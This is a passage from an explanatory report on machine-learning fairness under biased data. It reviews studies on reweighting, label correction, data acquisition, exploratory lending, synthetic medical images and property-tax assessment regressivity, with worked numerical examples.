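In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of these results. They imagine a fair world and a biased process that distorts its data, either by changing labels or by dropping cases. As in Blum and Stangl's model, the bias depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

Changed labels do not affect a model's approval rates, but missing cases do, as the loan example showed. A method that closes the gap missing cases create in the records goes too far, which is why Wick and colleagues saw overcorrection.

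Favier and colleagues also argue that reweighting can reverse missing cases but not changed labels. This is because the two change the odds of repayment differently. Suppose half of a group's repayers are either missing from the records or listed as defaulters. For each case, the table shows what the bank would see for three kinds of applicant, and the weight on recorded repayers that would restore the true odds.

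| True chance of repaying | Recorded chance, half of repayers missing | Weight needed | Recorded chance, half mislabelled | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.8% | 2 | 45% | 11 |
| 60% | 42.9% | 2 | 30% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 2 | 10% | 2.25 |

Removing a random half of the repaid loans from the data halves every applicant's odds of repayment, so giving the remaining repaid loans a single weight corrects the bias. Mislabelling repaid loans as defaults distorts the odds most for applicants who are likely to repay, so the correct weight varies between applicants.

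This result and Blum and Stangl's proof that reweighting finds the right rule under label bias can both hold, because the two teams define success differently. Favier and colleagues want to restore every applicant's true probability, while Blum and Stangl want only the right yes-or-no decision, which requires the right weight only for applicants at the 50% cutoff. In this example, that weight is 3.

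A wide range of weights works in Blum and Stangl's model because it has no applicants near the cutoff. Real applicant pools do, so the base rate matters. If a bank weights the disadvantaged group's recorded repayers until the group's base rate matches the other group's, the weight is 3 only when half of each group repays. If 75% repay, the weight is 5, and the bank's model approves anyone in the disadvantaged group with more than a one-in-three chance of repaying. If 30% repay, the weight is 2.4 and the cutoff rises to 58%.

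The standard reweighting method, by Kamiran and Calders, adjusts both groups to the pooled rate of positives in the records. Favier and colleagues note that this exactly reverses the loss of cases only if the pooled rate is correct. In the loan example, with 80% of group B's repayers missing, the pooled rate is 44% instead of 50%. Both groups would then face the same cutoff, but it would be 56%.

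The experiments only partly support the theory. Favier and colleagues generated artificial data with equal base rates, added each bias in increasing amounts and scored the models on the fair data. A method that trains a model against a second model that predicts each person's group did best under label bias but struggled with missing cases, as predicted. Reweighting did poorly under label bias, also as predicted, but it did poorly on missing cases too. They had no firm explanation for this but suspect that the random forests they used respond weakly to weights.

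### How fairness methods hold up as bias grows

In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested nine fair training methods, counting two versions of one method separately, on an artificial dataset and four public ones on income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending. In the training data, they kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases and, independently, between 10% and 100% of its negative cases, which gave 100 combinations. Separately, they changed between 0% and 90% of the group's positive labels to negative. They did not alter the test data.

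On the original data, most of the fairness methods lost some accuracy in exchange for fairness, and some were less fair than plain logistic regression. As the added bias grew, logistic regression trained on the original data often beat most of them on both accuracy and fairness. Even when trained on the biased data, logistic regression stayed fairly stable and was often fairer than the fairness methods. A developer who can obtain correct records would therefore often gain more from them than from a fairness method.

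Three methods stayed stable: Kamiran and Calders' weights, Jiang and Nachum's weights, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of models on reweighted data and picks among them at random. A version of exponentiated gradient that uses a single model was very unstable, and the researchers suggest that randomness may help.

They also proved a bound for Kamiran and Calders' weights when cases are missing. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. With enough records, the reweighted model's error is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible error, however many cases are missing. The bound is too loose to give a bank much assurance. Even with four equal combinations (α = 1), if the lowest possible error is 5%, the bound guarantees only that the model's error is at most 80%. The bound also requires a hundred times as many records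 if only a tenth of the cases remain.

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn found reweighting stable under label bias, whereas Favier and colleagues found it weak. The studies used different models and standards. The first tested whether error rates and equalized odds changed much as the bias grew, and a method can keep both stable without coming close to the fair world.

### Repairing individual labels

Other corrections change the suspect labels themselves. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, compared six general methods for finding and fixing wrong labels. In public datasets on subjects such as phishing and credit, they gave one group incorrect positive labels at increasing rates. In a second version, they also gave the other group incorrect negative labels.

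Hybrid Label Noise Correction raised AUC and narrowed the gap in false positive rates between groups, measured on clean test labels. It sorts records into clusters and trusts those whose label matches the cluster's. It then trains two very different models on the trusted records and relabels a doubtful record only when both models agree. A method that relabels records by cluster alone had the smallest gaps, even at the highest noise rates, but a lower AUC. A small gap alone does not show that a model is accurate, because the false positive rate can be equally high in both groups.

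The method that restored the most labels produced a model barely different from one trained on the damaged data. One possible reason is that which labels are wrong matters more than how many. Suppose 1,000 records contain 100 wrong labels, all of them against group B. A method that fixes 40 of these and changes no others leaves 940 correct labels, but the remaining 60 errors are all against group B. A method that fixes all 100 but wrongly changes 80 others, spread evenly over both groups, leaves 920 correct labels and removes most of the bias.

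Developers without clean test labels may overestimate a model's AUC if they correct the test set with the same method as the training set. This happened with three of the six methods that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tried.

The dataset's "groups" were often arbitrary columns, so these results are better evidence about the methods than about real discrimination. In *Fair-OBNC*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic task, detecting fraud in bank account applications, and grouped applicants by whether they were at least 50 years old. They adapted the method that had restored the most labels so that it changes a label only if this also brings the groups' rates of positive labels closer together. They shuffled the age column so that age had no real connection with fraud, then labelled some honest older applicants as fraudsters.

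When 5% of the older group's honest applicants were mislabelled, the adapted method's labels matched the original labels 97.9% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the unadapted method. That is only slightly better than the roughly 97.5% match from leaving the records alone, since the mislabelling affected one of two equal groups and so only about 2.5% of all labels.

Across the noise levels, models trained on the corrected labels scored on average 150% higher on demographic parity than models trained on the damaged ones, but they caught slightly fewer frauds. This trade-off appeared even though the test labels were clean and age was irrelevant by design, so clean test data do not guarantee a gain in both fairness and accuracy. The correction probably did some damage of its own, since at the 5% level it relabelled about 20% of the real frauds among older applicants as honest.

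*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) trains a model only on the favoured group, applies it to the other group, and changes that group's negative labels to positive wherever the model predicts a positive. This assumes that the same pattern holds in both groups. On artificial data with 20% label bias, the method made 86.7% of the necessary changes, compared with 71.9% for a naive method that trains on everyone. Its F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the naive method, but it also wrongly changed more labels. The F1 scores compare the two corrections and don't show a gain over untreated data.

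On real datasets, Sengamedu and Pham report only the ratio of the groups' selection rates. It rose from 0.31 to 0.67 for income and from 0.62 to 1.16 for COMPAS, which is past parity (1.0). Without accuracy figures, these results cannot show that fairness and accuracy improved together.

### Choosing which examples to trust

A developer can also leave the labels unchanged and learn how much weight to give each record. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the developer has a small extra dataset with unbiased labels. Its method, Fair-BADS, gives more weight to training examples that are consistent with this dataset. It learns the weights and the model separately for each group and pulls the results towards a common centre, so that the larger group does not dominate.

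They tested the method on gender prediction in three face photo datasets, after adding label bias at two levels. The table compares ordinary training with one of the method's three variants.

| Photographs | Bias level | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.2 | 84.8% → 85.1% | 6.2 → 6.2 | 8.8 → 11.6 |
| UTKFace | 0.4 | 77.0% → 78.7% | 25.2 → 21.9 | 29.1 → 30.9 |
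| LFW-A | 0.2 | 88.4% → 90.2% | 14.2 → 12.9 | 4.1 → 4.2 |
| LFW-A | 0.4 | 82.1% → 85.9% | 27.3 → 16.2 | 19.2 → 5.2 |
| FairFace | 0.2 | 71.6% → 71.8% | 17.0 → 14.0 | 19.8 → 16.5 |
| FairFace | 0.4 | 65.6% → 66.2% | 39.2 → 34.1 | 40.2 → 35.0 |

The largest joint gain is for LFW-A at the higher bias level, but the groups there are faces with and without heavy make-up, so it is weak evidence about demographic groups. On FairFace, where the groups are Black and White people, the gaps narrowed by 3 to 5 points, but the accuracy gains are smaller than the variation between runs. On UTKFace, accuracy rose while the equal opportunity gap widened, so whether that is a joint gain depends on the fairness measure chosen. It is also unclear from the description of the set-up whether the test labels were clean.

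When no trusted dataset exists, Zhang and colleagues use the predictions of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. On LFW-A at the higher bias level, this gave an accuracy of 84.7%, still above ordinary training, and a demographic parity gap of 19.2 points. The approach relies on CLIP's predictions being unbiased. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) presents a related method that favours examples less affected by label bias and needs no estimate of how many labels are wrong. According to the paper, earlier work on data selection neglected label bias by validating on supposedly clean data.

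### Mapping records to a fair world

Leininger and colleagues define a fair world as one where race and sex have no causal effect on credit risk, and they change the variables as well as the labels. They tested two methods that estimate what each person's record would look like in that world. Both methods keep each person's rank within their own group. For example, if an applicant from the disadvantaged group has more debt than 40% of that group, the methods replace that amount with one higher than the debts of 40% of the other group.

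In 25 simulations of a credit decision, models trained on unchanged data received an increasingly strong penalty for unequal predictions. As fairness rose, AUC fell on the unchanged test data but rose on test data from the simulated fair world and on test data that either method had transformed. Models trained directly on transformed data had a demographic parity gap of at most 2 points, down from 17.5. Their AUC was 0.886 or 0.893, depending on the method, compared with 0.887 for the original model.

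Leininger and colleagues then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Transforming the data cut the model's demographic parity gap from 19 points to about 1. AUC was 0.716 before the transformation and 0.712 or 0.713 after, but these values come from different test data, so they do not measure a gain or a loss.

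Nobody can observe the fair world for real mortgages, so the researchers transformed the test data too. AUC again rose with fairness on the transformed data. But the transformation is designed to make the two groups' outcomes alike, so a model with equal approval rates will tend to score better on these data whatever caused the original difference. The label also records whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the difference came from lenders refusing people who would have repaid.

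### What "clean" labels assume

The main objection to every experiment of this kind is that the researchers declare some data clean and choose the bias themselves, so the results show what a correction would achieve if the real bias were of the assumed kind. Wick and colleagues accept that their argument can seem circular, since they assume the truth is fair and then find that fairness helps. They reply that the result was not inevitable, because a model that guesses at random is also fair, though inaccurate.

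Wick and colleagues note that their COMPAS records cover one county over a short period and follow people for only two years, and that using them assumes the police caught every crime. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, the "clean" labels are already biased before the experiment adds any bias.

According to Leininger and colleagues, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian distinguish people's real traits, which nobody can observe, from the recorded versions in a dataset. These records may distort the traits of some groups more than others. Reoffending is a trait of interest, and a recorded new offence is its proxy. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of school grades, where discrimination may lead to higher grades in one group than in another with equal potential.

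A label can therefore be wrong in two ways. A clerk may have recorded the proxy incorrectly, as when a bank lists someone who repaid a loan as having defaulted, or the record may be accurate but the proxy a poor measure of the trait. Experiments that flip labels imitate both errors in the same way, but the two errors require different evidence.

The bank can look for recording errors by checking a random sample of files. Suppose it re-examines 100 recorded defaulters from each group and finds that 15 in one group and 5 in the other had in fact repaid. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. To detect a difference of 3 points as reliably, the bank would need about 800 files from each group.

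When a label is a poor proxy for the trait of interest, checking the files doesn't help, because the files are accurate. The developer needs a second measure closer to the trait, as when researchers compared patients' health care costs with how ill they were. Datasets with both a biased and an unbiased label for the same people allow a direct test. Favier and colleagues cite one that Lenders and Calders published in 2023, and report that experiments on it confirm that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy can be an artefact of biased test labels.

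The recorded data can also rule out some assumptions. In one of Favier and colleagues' small examples, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have positive labels. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. Random mislabelling would have broken that pattern, so the men's true rate of positives must be about 71%. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have positive labels, so mislabelling can have hidden at most a third of the women's positives. The women's true rate is therefore 41% or less, which means that label bias alone could not have produced these data from equal base rates.

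The same data do fit a different assumption, that men and women with the same degree have the same true chances and that the records list a third of the truly positive women as negative. The test needs accurate probability estimates, which a real dataset of this size could not provide, and it assumes that the bias is equally strong at every level of education.

The choice of test labels depends on the model's purpose. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should score its model on actual repayment, even if its staff still record some repayers as defaulters. Test labels with the same errors as the training data are appropriate only when the goal is to predict what will be recorded.

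If the true labels are unavailable, a developer can repeat the experiment over a range of plausible biases, as Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn recommend. In the version of the loan example where the groups really differ, the right rule approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Equal opportunity then lowers accuracy from 80% to about 75% if no repayers are missing from group B's records. The loss stays at about 5 points until more than three quarters of group B's repayers are missing, after which equal opportunity raises accuracy by about 2 points. A bank with evidence that its records include at least half of those repayers should not expect the constraint to improve its predictions.

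## Experiments that choose which new data to acquire

Most of the experiments so far drew extra examples from the dataset they started with. A hospital that has already used all its own records can't do this, but it can get records from other hospitals, pay experts to label examples from a large unlabelled collection, or generate artificial examples. A bank can also lend to some people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

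### Records from other hospitals

Adding records from another source reduces variance, but it can also make the training set less like the people the model will serve, a problem called distribution shift. *The Data Addition Dilemma* describes this conflict with a simple model. Suppose a hospital's own 1,000 records differ from its future patients by 0.1 on some scale, and another hospital's records differ by 0.5. If the differences average in proportion to the number of records, adding 1,000 outside records raises the difference to 0.3, and adding 3,000 raises it to 0.4. Each extra record also reduces variance by less than the one before. Real measures of difference don't average this neatly, but the paper proves that adding a sufficiently different source still moves the training data further from the target population.

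One experiment used eICU, a public database of intensive care stays in US hospitals, which identifies each hospital by a number. Researchers chose 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each and trained models to predict which patients would die. Adding data from hospital 443 raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

Differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races did not reliably predict which records would transfer well. A classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart was a somewhat better guide. The more easily it separated them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, so this measure explained about 9% of the variation. It was still useful at hospital 199, where adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855. Adding data from the three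 least similar lowered it to 0.826, despite the larger training set.

The effects on fairness were less consistent. At hospital 443, adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 33 points to 5. At hospital 199, the same procedure lowered worst-group accuracy from 75% to 50% and widened the gap from 20 points to 45, although overall AUC improved. The researchers suspect that small samples caused this result. Only 42 of hospital 199's 2,529 patients are Black, so a random test set of 400 would include about seven of them. Two changed predictions would move that group's accuracy by almost 30 points.

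Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, looked more closely at racial groups in the same 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 local patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from one other hospital or, as a control, 1,000 more local patients. In another version, they added up to 1,000 patients from a single racial group. They repeated the experiments on MIMIC-IV, a set of records from one Boston hospital, treating emergency, urgent and elective admissions as separate sources.

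At hospital 458, every added source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every source reduced accuracy for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 420, accuracy improved overall and for White patients but sometimes fell sharply for Black and "Other" patients, even when the extra patients came from hospital 420 itself. In the Boston data, adding urgent admissions to emergency ones lowered accuracy for Black emergency patients by 2.1 points and changed overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

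Tan and colleagues then tested three rules a hospital might use to choose a data source for a particular group. It could pick the source where the group has the largest share, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from that group most resemble its own. None of these rules reliably predicted a gain. The test of similarity was weak, though, because each hospital had only 11 others to borrow from. With 11 data points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the test would usually miss one as weak as the −0.30 found earlier. These results don't support basing a purchase on any of the rules alone, but similarity may still have a modest effect.

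### Mean discrepancy and recalibration

Tan and colleagues found a better explanation in what they call mean discrepancy, the absolute difference between a model's average prediction for a group and the group's average outcome. In the original loan example, the model approves 54% of the smaller group and 60% of the group repays, so the mean discrepancy is 6 points. The model refuses 36 repayers and approves 24 defaulters. Of these mistakes, 24 in each direction cancel out, which leaves 12 among 200 people, or 6%.

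A group's error rate is at least as large as its mean discrepancy, because a model that predicts ten too few positives must have missed at least ten. Across the hospitals, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy. When an added data source reduced a minority group's discrepancy, accuracy for that group tended to rise.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Few intensive care patients die, so if a model rarely predicts death, nearly all of its errors are missed deaths and few cancel out. If a model predicts that nobody will die, its error rate and mean discrepancy both equal the death rate. Such a model would be 98.1% accurate at hospital 73, where 1.9% of patients died, so high accuracy alone is little evidence that a model is useful there.

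The measure does help explain why adding data from another source can help one group and harm another. If a model predicts too few deaths among Black patients, records from a hospital with a higher death rate may correct it. The same records could make the model predict too many deaths in a group for which it was already about right. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing the source that most reduces the discrepancy for the target group. But to calculate that reduction, a hospital must train a model with the new source and compare its predictions with real outcomes, and it could use the same comparison to measure accuracy directly.

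A hospital can also reduce the discrepancy without new data by recalibrating the model. Tan and colleagues did this with 200 patients who were not in the training data, using isotonic regression, which replaces each risk score with the death rate observed at about that score without reversing the order of any two patients. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in points, after they added 1,000 patients from the best, median and worst sources, with and without recalibration.

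| Source added | Black patients (without / with) | "Other" patients (without / with) | White patients (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 | +6.1 / +8.7 | +2.3 / +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 | +1.2 / +0.1 | +0.7 / +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 | −3.4 / −13.0 | −3.4 / +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining new data with recalibration generally works best, but in the table recalibration helped consistently only for White patients. For the other two groups it made the worst case worse, and for Black patients it also reduced the best gain. The combination makes sense in principle, since extra records can help a model rank patients by risk and recalibration corrects how many deaths it predicts.

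One likely reason is that the 200 patients came from the same mix as the training data. When half of that mix comes from another hospital, recalibration adjusts the model to the average death rate of the two hospitals. In nearly every hospital, most of the 200 would also have been White. A hospital would probably do better to recalibrate on its own patients and check the result for each group. It should also expect worse results than those in the "best" row, because Tan and colleagues identified the best source only after seeing the test results.

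### Choosing examples batch by batch

A developer with a large pool of examples and a limited budget can buy a few, retrain the model, and use the result to decide what to buy next.

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose always sampling from the group that the current model serves worst. The method measures each group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draws one new example from the group with the highest loss, adjusts the model slightly to fit that example, and repeats. The final model is the average of all the models along the way. For models such as logistic regression, they prove that after T steps the expected loss of the worst-served group is at most

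lowest achievable worst-group loss + WL/√T + 2R.

W and L are constants that describe the model and the data, and R is the error from measuring losses on a limited comparison set. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the middle term, but R depends mainly on the group with the fewest comparison examples. A bank with little data on a group may therefore struggle to tell whether its model performs worst on that group.

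*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) handles uncertainty about a group's loss with "optimism", a principle from research on repeated choices under uncertainty. Optimism treats an option with few trials as if it were better than its results so far suggest, so a group with few examples gets more until the developer can judge its loss.

Abernethy and colleagues say their approach avoids levelling down because it accepts a loss for one group only if the worst-served group gains. They acknowledge that if one group is hard to predict whatever the data, as in the earlier example with unequal floors, the method will keep sampling from it and neglect everyone else. To counter this, they mix the whole population into each group's loss, so that the method also gives weight to overall performance.

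Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm*, choose individual examples and do not need to know which group each one belongs to. Their method, fair influential sampling, starts with a model trained on a small labelled set. It also needs a validation set in which the developer knows everyone's group and true label. It then repeats these steps:

1. Guess a label for each unlabelled candidate, since buying every label would be too expensive.
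2. Estimate how training on that candidate would change accuracy and fairness on the validation set.
3. Discard candidates that would harm either one, and rank the rest by how much they would improve fairness.
4. Buy the true labels of the highest-ranked candidates, repeat the estimates with those labels, and keep the ones that still pass.
5. Train on the new examples, and reject the updated model if validation accuracy has fallen too far.

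The second step uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that shows how a loss changes as each parameter increases. Training on a candidate moves the parameters against the candidate's gradient, so the predicted change in a validation loss is

−η × (candidate's gradient · validation gradient),

where η is the size of the training step and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and η is 0.1, the accuracy loss has gradient (1, −1) and the fairness loss has gradient (1, 1). A candidate with gradient (2, 1) would change the accuracy loss by −0.1 and the fairness loss by −0.3, so the method keeps it. A candidate with gradient (−1, 2) would lower the fairness loss by 0.1 but raise the accuracy loss by 0.3, so the method rejects it.

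Pang and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs (the CelebA dataset), income data (Adult) and COMPAS. They compared it with the starting model and with a model that received randomly chosen new examples. Each cell gives accuracy, then the demographic parity gap in points.

| Task and groups | Starting model | Random new examples | Chosen new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: does the person look young? (men, women) | 75.5% / 19.0 | 76.3% / 15.8 | 76.3% / 10.4 |
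| Adult: high income? (under 30, 30 and over) | 66.5% / 25.5 | 76.5% / 20.9 | 76.6% / 21.4 |
| COMPAS: reoffends? (African American, others) | 67.5% / 33.3 | 68.9% / 30.5 | 69.0% / 29.9 |

All three tasks improved in both fairness and accuracy over the starting model, but on Adult and COMPAS, random examples produced almost all of the gain. Careful selection made a clear difference only for the photographs, but the 10.4-point gap there varied by about 6 points between runs. On another CelebA task, judging whether a face is attractive, the chosen examples gave a smaller gap than random ones (28.5 points versus 36.7) but lower accuracy (68.0% versus 69.6%). The method can output such models because Pang and colleagues set its tolerance to allow a 5-point drop in validation accuracy.

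The validation set is also useful as training data. In a separate comparison, Pang and colleagues took the model trained on random examples and trained it further on the validation set, with a penalty for unfairness. On Adult this raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.2% and cut the gap from 23.6 to 16.1 points. On COMPAS it cut the gap from 31.6 to 13.6 points, but accuracy fell from 69.6% to 60.4%. A developer who already has a small, well-labelled set with group information should try using it this way before building a more elaborate selection system.

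### Outcomes for people a lender refused

The methods above assume that a developer can obtain the true label of any example, but a bank cannot observe the outcome of a loan it never made. If the bank in the original example starts using its model, it approves 108 people from the smaller group and later sees 24 of them default. It never learns that 36 of the people it refused would have repaid. Its next training set can therefore help it correct its mistaken approvals but not its mistaken refusals.

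Reweighting cannot supply outcomes for types of applicants the bank has always refused. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, collect these outcomes by approving a limited number of such applicants. In each round, their method treats a type as known if the bank has observed enough outcomes for it. A model trained on the known types decides on applicants of those types. The bank then approves some of the other applicants at random, observes who repays, and adds a type to the known ones once it has enough outcomes.

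A cap on the false discovery rate, the share of approved applicants who default, limits the cost. If the cap is α and the bank holds its model to a stricter rate α₁ among known applicants, the number it can approve for exploration is

known approvals × (α − α₁) / (1 − α).

If the bank caps its overall default rate at 15%, holds known applicants to a stricter 7.5% and approves 1,000 of them, it can explore 88 other applicants. Even if all 88 default, total defaults will be about 163 out of 1,088, or 15%. The bank can also explore more applicants from groups it knows little about, and can add a fairness constraint to the model for known applicants.

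Keswani and colleagues proved that, with enough applicants per round, the cap holds with high probability and the model's results for each group eventually match those of the best model that respects the cap. The number of applicants needed grows with the number of kinds of applicant, which can be very large when a bank records many variables.

They simulated 40 rounds of lending with records on about 251,000 Californians, of whom 93% were White and 7% Black. They treated anyone with an income above $50,000 as someone who would repay a loan. They ran a similar simulation with 1,000 German credit records, comparing men and women. Each repaid loan earned 200 and each default cost 500, so approving an applicant with an even chance of repaying, in order to gather data, lost the lender 150 on average. The table gives average revenue per round and the gap between groups in the approval rate for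 applicants who would repay.

| Method | Income data: revenue / gap | German data: revenue / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with every outcome known | 75,700 / 12 points | 9,700 / 15 points |
| Fairness constraint, no exploration | 71,100 / 11 points | 8,700 / 6 points |
| Exploration without fairness measures | 71,500 / 8 points | 6,400 / 8 points |
| Exploration with both fairness measures | 74,100 / 6 points | 8,800 / 6 points |

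Exploration with both fairness measures earned 2% less than the model with every outcome on the income data and 9% less on the German data, but no real lender could have that model. Compared with the fairness constraint alone, which a lender could use, exploration raised revenue by 4% and almost halved the gap on the income data, but made hardly any difference on the German data. The standard errors are larger than most of these differences, so the evidence for a joint gain is weak. The table also reports revenue instead of accuracy.

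The cap itself made a bigger difference. On the income data, the method from *Don't Throw it Away!*, which has no cap, lost about 17,000 per round because in the early rounds it approved many people who could not repay.

The simulation also reveals every outcome before the next round, whereas real loans can take years to repay. Exploratory loans can harm borrowers as well as the lender, because a default can damage a borrower's credit record.

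### Synthetic examples

If real examples of a group are scarce, a developer can train a generative model on existing data and use it to produce more. However, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out that a generator that faithfully copies biased data also copies the bias. A developer can still choose how many examples to generate for each group. According to *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026), equal numbers are not necessarily best, and differences between synthetic and real data can add more bias.

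Some results in medical imaging are nevertheless promising. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model trained on synthetic images before real ones. When patients were divided into eight groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, the model outperformed an ordinary one for seven groups in one collection of X-rays and for all eight in another.

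Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, studied COVID-19 detection in chest CT scans. They adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to produce scans for a requested sex, age group and diagnosis, and generated 2,000 images for each of the 20 combinations. The table shows the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, for ten groups defined by sex and age.

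| Training images | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, together | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic first, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Adding the synthetic images improved both the average and the worst group's result, while balancing the real images lowered the average. When Ibrahim and colleagues mixed the synthetic images with only 500 real ones, performance got worse, and mixing needed about 20,000 real images to beat real data alone on average. With little real data, training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards worked much better, probably because the real images could then correct faults the model had learned from the synthetic ones.

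These gains may be inflated. The generator was trained on 62,829 real images that were not used to train the 58,499-image model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of synthetic data. The researchers also appear to have tested the classifiers on those same 62,829 images, in which case the synthetic images could carry information about the test patients. The generator was also poor at producing the requested age. A separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only about a third of the images, compared with a fifth expected from guessing among five groups. A stronger test would use patients whose images trained neither the generator nor the classifier, and would include a model trained on all the real images.

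### What to check before paying for data

The first data to acquire may need to be test data, because developers who cannot measure a group's error rate cannot tell whether new data have improved it. If a model is about 80% accurate for a group, a test on eight people has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. The margin is about 8 points with 100 people and about 4 with 400.

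With enough test data, the bank can separate errors by type. In the loan example, 12 of the smaller group's 60 errors arise because the model approves too few people overall, and recalibrating on the bank's own records may fix some of those at little cost. Of the other 48, 24 are people who were refused but would have repaid, and 24 are people who were approved but defaulted. To reduce these errors, the model must get better at distinguishing people who will repay from people who will default.

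The bank can then ask each seller for a few hundred records and train one model with them and one without. It should test both on its own applicants, group by group, and compare the results with those from adding the same number of records chosen at random or from its own files. Only the people on whom the two models disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree about 20 of 200 people in the smaller group, and the model trained with the seller's records is right about 14 of them. Its accuracy for that group is 4 points higher, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the bank should test more people before signing a large contract.

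A classifier trained to distinguish the seller's records from the bank's own can help rule out sources that differ greatly from the bank's data, but it cannot show which groups will benefit. The bank should also ask which applicants the seller refused. If both lenders turned away the same kinds of people, the purchased records will have the same gap as the bank's own, and the bank can fill it only by lending to some of those people.

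## Evidence from systems in use: property tax, health care, face analysis and credit

The experiments described so far used stored datasets and starting models that researchers had built. Counties, hospitals and lenders already run prediction systems. Outsiders can sometimes measure how those systems treat different people but can rarely change them, so much of the evidence for joint gains still comes from simulation.

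### Property tax and regressivity

US counties tax homes in proportion to their value. Most homes do not sell in a given year, so a local assessor estimates what each would sell for. Smith and colleagues compared these estimates with actual prices for 26 million single-family home sales between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties.

The fairness measure for property tax is regressivity, which means that owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. A 1% tax costs the first owner $1,200, or 1.2% of what the home is worth, and the second owner $3,600, or 0.9%.

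Assessors often summarise this with the price-related differential, which is the average ratio of assessed value to price divided by the ratio of total assessed value to total price. For these two homes it is 1.05/0.96, or 1.09. A value above 1 means that cheaper homes have higher ratios, and the assessors' professional association accepts values from 0.98 to 1.03. Economists often prefer the log coefficient, the slope of the line relating the log of the ratio to the log of the price. It is zero for a proportional tax and negative for a regressive one, and here it is −0.21. Smith and colleagues use both, plus a third measure based on how tax is distributed across homes ranked by price.

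Unlike the error gaps in earlier sections, regressivity is measured across home prices rather than between groups, and it depends on the direction of the errors. A county that values every home 15% too high makes large errors but still taxes owners in proportion to their homes' value. A county that values cheap homes 20% too low and expensive homes 20% too high makes equally large percentage errors for both, but its tax is progressive. Perfectly accurate valuations would be fair by this measure, just as perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds.

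Missing data can make assessments regressive even when nobody intends it. Suppose two houses have the same size and age, but one is renovated and sells for $300,000 while the other is run-down and sells for $200,000. An assessor who cannot see inside values both at $250,000, which is 25% too high for the cheaper house and 17% too low for the more expensive one. Knowing the condition of each house would correct both errors. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Many of the others used tables that assign a value to each bedroom or square foot, or compared each home with similar ones chosen by hand.

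Assessments were regressive in 98% of counties as measured by the log coefficient, and counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones. The 98% is probably too high. If a seller accepts a low offer by chance, the recorded price falls and the ratio of assessed value to price rises, which looks like regressivity. This matters less when researchers compare two models on the same sales, because the chance variation in prices is the same for both.

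### When accuracy and fairness move together

Smith and colleagues derive a formula for when a more accurate model is also a fairer one. It uses the logarithms of prices and predictions. For models A and B,

change in log coefficient from A to B = ½ [(Var_B − Var_A) + (M_B² − M_A²) − (MSE_B − MSE_A)] / Var(log price).

Var_A is the variance of model A's predictions, meaning how widely they spread across homes (and not the sampling error that Chen and colleagues call variance). M_A is the difference between A's average prediction and the average price, and MSE_A is A's mean squared error. The formula comes from expanding the squared error, which equals

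Var(predictions) + M² + Var(log price) − 2 × covariance of predictions and log prices.

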